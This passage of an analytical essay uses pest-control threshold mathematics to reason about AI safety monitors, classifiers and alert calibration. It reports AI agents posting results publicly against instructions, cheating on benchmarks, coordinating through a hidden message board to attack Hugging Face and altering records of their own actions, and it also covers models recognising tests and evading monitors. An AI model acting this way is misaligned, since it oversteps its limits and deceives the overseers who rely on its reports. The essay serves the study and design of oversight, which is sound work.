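In some tests, the instructions also told the model to recheck its work if its confidence was below 50%. With these instructions, the low confidence figure raised Phi-4's success rate after a wrong step from 3.5% to 38.5%, a gain of 35 points. After a correct step, it lowered the rate from 90.3% to 81.2%, a loss of about 9 points. The break-even precision is therefore 9 / (35 + 9), or about 20%, so almost four in five flags could be wrong before the response did more harm than good. The other models had higher break-even precisions, so they could tolerate fewer false flags.

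| Model | Break-even precision, standard instructions | Break-even precision, instructions to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 44.6% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 81.4% |

Theron warns that the 20.5% is a best case because it assumes the monitor flags the exact step where the error occurred. The loss on correct steps was not statistically significant, so its size is uncertain. The Phi-4 tests used only 25 solutions with an error and 18 without.

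The acceptable rate of false flags depends heavily on the model being monitored. Suppose one step in ten is wrong and a monitor catches 80% of the wrong steps. If each flag triggers an instruction to recheck, the monitor could falsely flag up to 34% of correct steps in Phi-4's work and still do some good, but only 2% in Mistral's.

### When reviewers can't read every flag

A flag sent for review achieves nothing until someone reads it. In the earlier example of a million conversations, a monitor flagged 10,089, of which 90 were bad. If all million arrive in one day and reviewers can read only 1,000 of the flagged conversations, a random selection will include about nine bad ones. Suppose a higher cut-off flags only 1,000 conversations, 50 of them bad. The monitor now misses half of the bad conversations instead of a tenth, but the reviewers find 50 instead of nine. They could get the same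 result with the old cut-off by reading the highest-scoring conversations first.

*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines services such as medical screening, where people flagged by an algorithm may ignore the invitation and people it didn't flag may ask for an appointment anyway. In the paper's example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of asking for the service, which rises to 60% if the algorithm flags them. The algorithm ranks people perfectly by need, but if more people ask than there are places, the service allocates the places at random. The table shows how many people who need the service will get it, calculated from these assumptions.

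| Places available | Flag the top 30% | Flag the top 40% | Flag the top 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 |
| 40 | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.0 |

Flagging the top 60% is best when there are 40 places, because it produces just enough requests to fill them. If there are only ten places, it is best to flag the top 30%. That produces 25 requests, but flagging fewer people would give more of the places to people the algorithm had not flagged, who need the service less on average. The choice of cut-off matters much more when places are plentiful, because a high cut-off then leaves many of them empty.

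If only flagged people asked for the service, the best cut-off would flag just enough people to fill the places. Many AI review queues are probably close to this situation, although user reports and appeals can also take up reviewers' time.

Chan and colleagues also simulated a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using data from eight hospitals. Commonly used thresholds achieved up to 40% less benefit than the best threshold. A model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.806 could outperform one with an area of 0.826 by up to 22.8% when each used its best threshold.

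### Screening in two stages

An operator can reduce false alarms and costs by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on what the first flags. This works like sending suspected quarantine pests to a laboratory.

Suppose the cheap check passes on 98% of bad conversations and 5% of harmless ones to the expensive check, which then flags 90% of the bad ones it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The rates multiply, so together the checks catch about 88% of bad conversations and falsely flag 0.1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that the cheap check adds 0.5% to computing costs and that running the expensive check on everything would add 24%. Using the two in sequence then adds about 1.7%.

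The simpler first check needs a low cut-off because any case it doesn't flag never reaches the more demanding second check. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to that second check. *Robust Real-time Extraction of Fiducial Facial Feature Points using Haar-like Features* (2015) describes an extreme example, a face detector with 15 stages that each keep at least 99.5% of faces and at most half of everything else. Together, the stages keep about 93% of faces and about 1 in 33,000 non-faces.

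Another design sends cases to a slower check only when the faster one is unsure, much as a grower with a middling mite count looks again later. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested this by sending on cases that scored within a set margin of the cut-off. A wider margin takes more time but misses fewer bad cases. On four of the data sets, tripling the margin barely changed the accuracy. On a fifth, where the faster check had an unusually low cut-off, most cases went to the last stage and the average check took 75 milliseconds instead of 59.

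#### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built "constitutional classifiers" to block harmful exchanges, such as requests for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early prototype refused too many harmless requests, but an updated version increased refusals by only 0.38%. Anthropic later reported that the updated version required 23.7% more computation.

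*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which screens all traffic with a probe that needs little computation and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation.

| | 2025 system | 2026 successor |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

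The refusal figures may not be strictly comparable. Anthropic describes the 0.38% as an increase in refusals of harmless queries, while the 0.05% is a share of real traffic and may include correct refusals. Most of the successor's refusals could still be mistakes. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the successor blocked all of them, only 100 of its 500 refusals per million requests would be correct.

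An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate for some users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the earlier system, reports a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26% on those from GPQA, a much harder science test. A working chemist could therefore get far more refusals than the average suggests. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms.

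### What developers do in practice

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of the most drastic response, pausing a deployment. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model that could work on its own for long periods. The model sometimes broke limits that earlier models had stayed within. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model also submitted them to a public GitHub project. After several such incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model.

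Before restoring limited access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and built tests based on the incidents. It also added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions, because each step can look acceptable when the overall result is not. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. A false alarm is therefore much less disruptive than if the monitor ended the run, so the threshold for flagging can be lower. But this approach relies on the judgement of a user who may be impatient for the task to finish.

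To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and missed only low-severity ones. Since OpenAI chose situations where it already knew of misbehaviour, the test provides little evidence about false alarms or new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

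OpenAI's July account omits how many sessions the monitor paused, how many of those pauses users overruled, and what share of bad actions the monitor missed. The first two numbers would give a rough estimate of the monitor's predictive value, and the third is needed to judge whether the cut-off is too high.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence of its Astra model's hacking abilities. According to the research firm Constellation Research, the safeguards include a multistage monitor that runs at every token the model produces and escalates concerns. SmarterX, an AI education company, reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, using roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.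 An alert after 30 minutes would come too late to block a reply, but it could still leave time to stop a run that lasts for days. A developer might accept that much extra computing for its riskiest internal work but not for all of its customers' traffic.

#### Guidelines for setting alerts

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the public safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Six explicitly described monitoring their models' outputs, and the other five mentioned it only vaguely. The comparison covers what companies say they do, not how many flags they raise or how many are false.

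They propose four guidelines for calibrating alerts:

1. Set and document how many false alarms and misses are tolerable, and record how many of each occur.
2. Recalibrate thresholds on a regular schedule, such as monthly or quarterly, and after events such as model updates or large changes in use. Log and validate each decision.
3. Combine automated detection with human review of serious alerts and with reports from users, researchers and partners.
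4. Prevent alert fatigue by ranking alerts, merging duplicates and sending them to the right people. The rules for suppressing alerts must be open to audit, and must never hide serious alerts or new types of anomaly.

The guidelines don't give numerical limits, which would have to depend on the response and its downsides. Sidhu and colleagues support using human reports by citing a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

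Recording misses is the hardest part, because nobody routinely reads the conversations that a monitor does not flag. In the example of a million conversations, the monitor missed ten bad ones among the almost 990,000 it did not flag. By the formula for quarantine surveys, an auditor reading unflagged conversations at random would need to check about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Reading more of those that scored just below the cut-off would probably find misses sooner, but not the ones that the monitor scored as completely harmless.

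## How far pest control is a guide to AI monitoring

The case for borrowing from pest control rests on an analogy. Pest scouts and AI monitors both rely on noisy indicators and sometimes misclassify what they find, and in both cases someone has to decide whether to act. Entomologists have spent decades finding out which rules work for scouts, so similar rules should work for monitors. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, but it is simple enough that someone may have made it before.

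The mathematics doesn't depend on the analogy, since Bayes' rule applies to any test. But a rule gives good advice only if its inputs are sound, and in pest control they usually are because five conditions roughly hold:

1. Some level of the problem is tolerable.
2. The damage per case is known.
3. Cases are independent, or cluster in a stable way.
4. The pests don't react to the monitoring.
5. Someone can establish which cases were real.

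### Tolerating some misbehaviour

A few pests and some damage are usually unavoidable and tolerable, according to UC IPM's *Establishing Action Thresholds*. AI developers treat minor faults similarly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each redid the last step of every task, and a monitor rated the results for misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

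| Severity of flag | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2, such as overstating success | 19.46% of tasks | 13.62% of tasks |
| 3, such as deleting cloud data without asking | 73 tasks (0.135%) | 34 tasks (0.063%) |
| 4, part of a broader misaligned plan | None | None |

About one in seven of Astra's tasks had a minor flag, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A threshold rule suits minor faults like these because an operator can track their rate and intervene if it gets too high.

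An operator wouldn't wait for severity-4 behaviour to become common before acting. A survey for a quarantine pest is a closer model, since one confirmed find is enough to trigger action. Finding no cases in 54,218 tasks gives 95% confidence, under the formula for those surveys, that the true rate is below about 1 in 18,000. That would still allow up to 55 cases in a million tasks, or 110 if the monitor detects only half of them.

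However, even a pest that is intolerable at any density needs a threshold for action. The guidance website Pesticide Environmental Stewardship advises setting the threshold low when a pest threatens health, which is different from having none. OpenAI reports that its severity-4 flags have so far all been false alarms or have come from artificial cases made to test the monitor. An operator who paused a deployment after every such flag in real use would have done so needlessly each time. Operators can therefore still follow pest control in setting separate rules for minor and severe behaviour, and in confirming a rare finding before responding drastically.

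### Knowing what each case costs

Farmers can easily determine the value of what they produce (farmdoc daily, 2018), so they can base a threshold on it. When control fails, someone can usually estimate the loss afterwards. For example, Wikifarmer's *Economics of Integrated Pest Management Adoption* puts the damage from whiteflies and pesticide resistance in Arizona cotton at $100 million in 1995.

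OpenAI's severity scale ranks incidents but doesn't specify how many minor faults are as bad as one severe one, so it can't supply the measure of harm that a break-even calculation needs. Severity 3, for example, means only that a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it.

Loss figures can be missing even for a major incident. In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated what the agents did and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), but it had agreed with OpenAI not to assess the extent of the security breach.

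The damage an AI agent can do also has no natural limit, whereas pests can destroy at most the whole crop. An agent can do harm worth far more than its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were working on test exercises. The average damage from many small incidents would be a poor estimate of the damage from an incident like that.

Growers often lack good figures too. UC IPM notes that researchers have established few thresholds for flower and nursery crops, partly because there are so many combinations of plant, pest and growing conditions. An operator without good figures can instead calculate how large the damage would have to be to justify acting.

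In the earlier example of a million conversations, a monitor raised about 111 false flags for each correct one. If each unnecessary stop costs $100, stopping the work after every flag is worthwhile when it prevents more than about $11,100 of damage per harmful case. An operator may not know whether a leaked password would cost $50,000 or $5 million, but either figure justifies stopping. If the plausible range were $1,000 to $50,000, the operator would need a better damage estimate before deciding, and improving the monitor's score would be less urgent.

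### Independent cases

Pests cluster, but sampling plans can allow for this as long as the pattern is stable. The attack on Hugging Face shows how badly the assumption of a stable pattern can fail with AI agents.

#### The shared message board

On 8 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program and retrieve a secret string as proof. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents with those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other in a system they all used.

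METR found that about 1,200 agents joined this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark scored their work. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the board, so this isn't the rate for agents in general. But the agents that did use it clearly didn't choose independently.

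Suppose an operator runs 1,200 agents a week. If each has an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 12 will do so in a typical week, and an audit will soon reveal the problem. Now suppose instead that each week there is a 1 in 60 chance that 700 agents join an attack together, and otherwise none do. The long-run average is still about 12 a week, but an operator who checks every agent for a year has a 42% chance of finding nothing.

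The attack also grew much faster than a pest population. Mites, for example, multiply slowly enough for a weekly check to catch them. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal data. Hundreds of others switched to the attack after a second agent reproduced the method, and by the afternoon about 700 were involved.

The break-even formula multiplies the number of pests by the injury each one does, but when AI agents cooperate, doubling their number might more than double the harm. METR concluded that the agents together reached milestones that similar agents working alone probably could not have reached, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

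#### Outbreaks are easier to notice

On the other hand, a monitor has more chances to catch a large group. If it has only a 1% chance of detecting each participant, and its misses are independent, it has a 99.9% chance of catching at least one of 700.

OpenAI tested its newer monitoring system by replaying the recorded activity from the attack. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the internet and the system flagged it within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These are OpenAI's own claims and, like its earlier replay test, they provide little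 evidence about false alarms.

Misses may not be independent either. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, monitored another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when it also saw GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or explain the difference, but AISI warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots.

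The methods for clustered samples remain useful if operators treat a group of agents as the unit. An auditor will learn more from a few agents in each of many launches than from many agents in one launch, just as a grower learns more from a sample spread over many trees. After confirming a flag, an operator should check the other agents that share a task or a system with the flagged agent. The time between checks also has to match the time agents need to spread a discovery, which may be hours.

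### Subjects that react to monitoring

When mites evolve resistance to a pesticide, a scout can still count them accurately and see that the spray has failed. With AI models, the monitoring itself can become unreliable.

#### When flags shape training

This could happen through training. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 of every million runs, and a monitor catches 90 of them. The developer then trains the model until it drops nine-tenths of the misbehaviour that the monitor can detect, but none of the rest. The monitor now catches only nine cases, so misbehaviour seems to have fallen by 90%, but 19 cases remain and the monitor's sensitivity has dropped from 90% to 47%. After another round of the same training, about 11 cases would remain and the monitor would catch about one.

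Training still helps in this example, but less than the flags suggest. METR (2026) raised a similar concern in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on tests and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this. If later models showed far fewer faults, METR might be more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

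#### When models recognise tests

Models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 746 transcripts from tests and real use to 12 models, and asked questions to find out whether the models could tell which was which. The area under the ROC curve ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three major developers did better than its predecessors. Li and colleagues also cite a report by Anthropic that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

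If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its error rates in testing won't match those in use. Exame describes an OpenAI study in which six models expressed this suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. The commentator thezvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of recognising tests in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

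A model may also behave badly during a test because it believes nothing is real. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment, and it attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, but AISI could not yet tell how much this affected its actions.

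#### Fewer flags and a weaker monitor

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many severe flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, but also that it is harder to monitor. Its chain of thought is less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and the model could sometimes escape detection when researchers instructed it to. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding simulation by reading the chain of thought, so some of the drop in flags could be due to missed cases.

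If few of the flags were false and the monitor caught 90% of Sol's severe cases, Sol's 73 flags would imply about 81 cases. Astra's 34 flags would imply the same number if the monitor caught only 42% of its cases. Sensitivity would therefore have to be far lower for Astra than for Sol to explain the whole difference.

Tests of the models' actions also suggest a real improvement. In 55.4% of runs on impossible or very hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked planted targets that it should have left alone, while Astra never did. But Astra may have recognised some of the tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its short evaluation were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. Astra probably misbehaves less than Sol, but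 how much less is uncertain.

Monitoring may become harder still. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can control their written reasoning and how well they perform without it. It concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable, though it calls both measures imperfect proxies. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that, in AISI's tests, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

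#### Recognising a test is not the same as acting on it

The best reply is that a model may notice a test and behave no differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models that measured the "compliance gap", the difference in how often a model complies depending on whether it thinks it is being observed. Only five of the models had a gap of more than 1%. The paper also cites a study which found that models' statements about being tested had limited effect on their behaviour.

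These results make it wrong to dismiss every test that a model recognises. But they are averages over particular models and tasks, so an evaluator can't assume they hold for a new model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because its outputs so often mentioned being tested.

This difference from pest control weakens the analogy most, because the other calculations depend on knowing the monitor's sensitivity. Operators can still use Bayes' rule and the break-even condition, but they need to remeasure error rates after each model update and test a range of values. They can also keep one check that never influences training, to reveal whether a fall in flags reflects a real improvement.

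Monitoring actions also helps. OpenAI expects that highly destructive actions would often be incriminating even without the chain of thought. Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect from actions alone because it can look like an honest failure.

### Establishing what really happened

In pest control, a laboratory can usually identify a mite's species, and an untreated plot shows how much damage the pest does. But with AI systems, experts may disagree about what counts as a case even when they have the full record.

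METR encountered this problem in June 2026 when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of one hour completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
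|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

More tasks would narrow the intervals but wouldn't show which method was right, because each method measures something different. Counting cheating as failure measures how well the model does the work as intended, while counting it as success comes closer to showing what it can achieve by any means. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

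Definitions also mattered in the Hugging Face investigation. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its data were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own actions, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. Agents had altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small tests, and the AI classifiers that METR used to find these alterations missed several cases. Pest scouts may misread a leaf, but they don't face this kind of tampering. Investigators of AI incidents do, so they need records that the agents can't alter.

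Pest researchers also have imperfect reference diagnoses, and some of their solutions apply to AI monitoring. They can compare inspectors whose errors are independent, or repeat a calculation under several assumptions to see whether the decision changes. For example, if an AI operator planned to add safeguards at a time horizon of four hours, all three of METR's estimates would lead to the same decision. At a threshold of 50 hours, the decision would depend on the scoring method, so the operator should choose the method before seeing the results.

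METR did not settle on a figure, but it used other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond existing models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It only needed to decide which side of a threshold the model was on.
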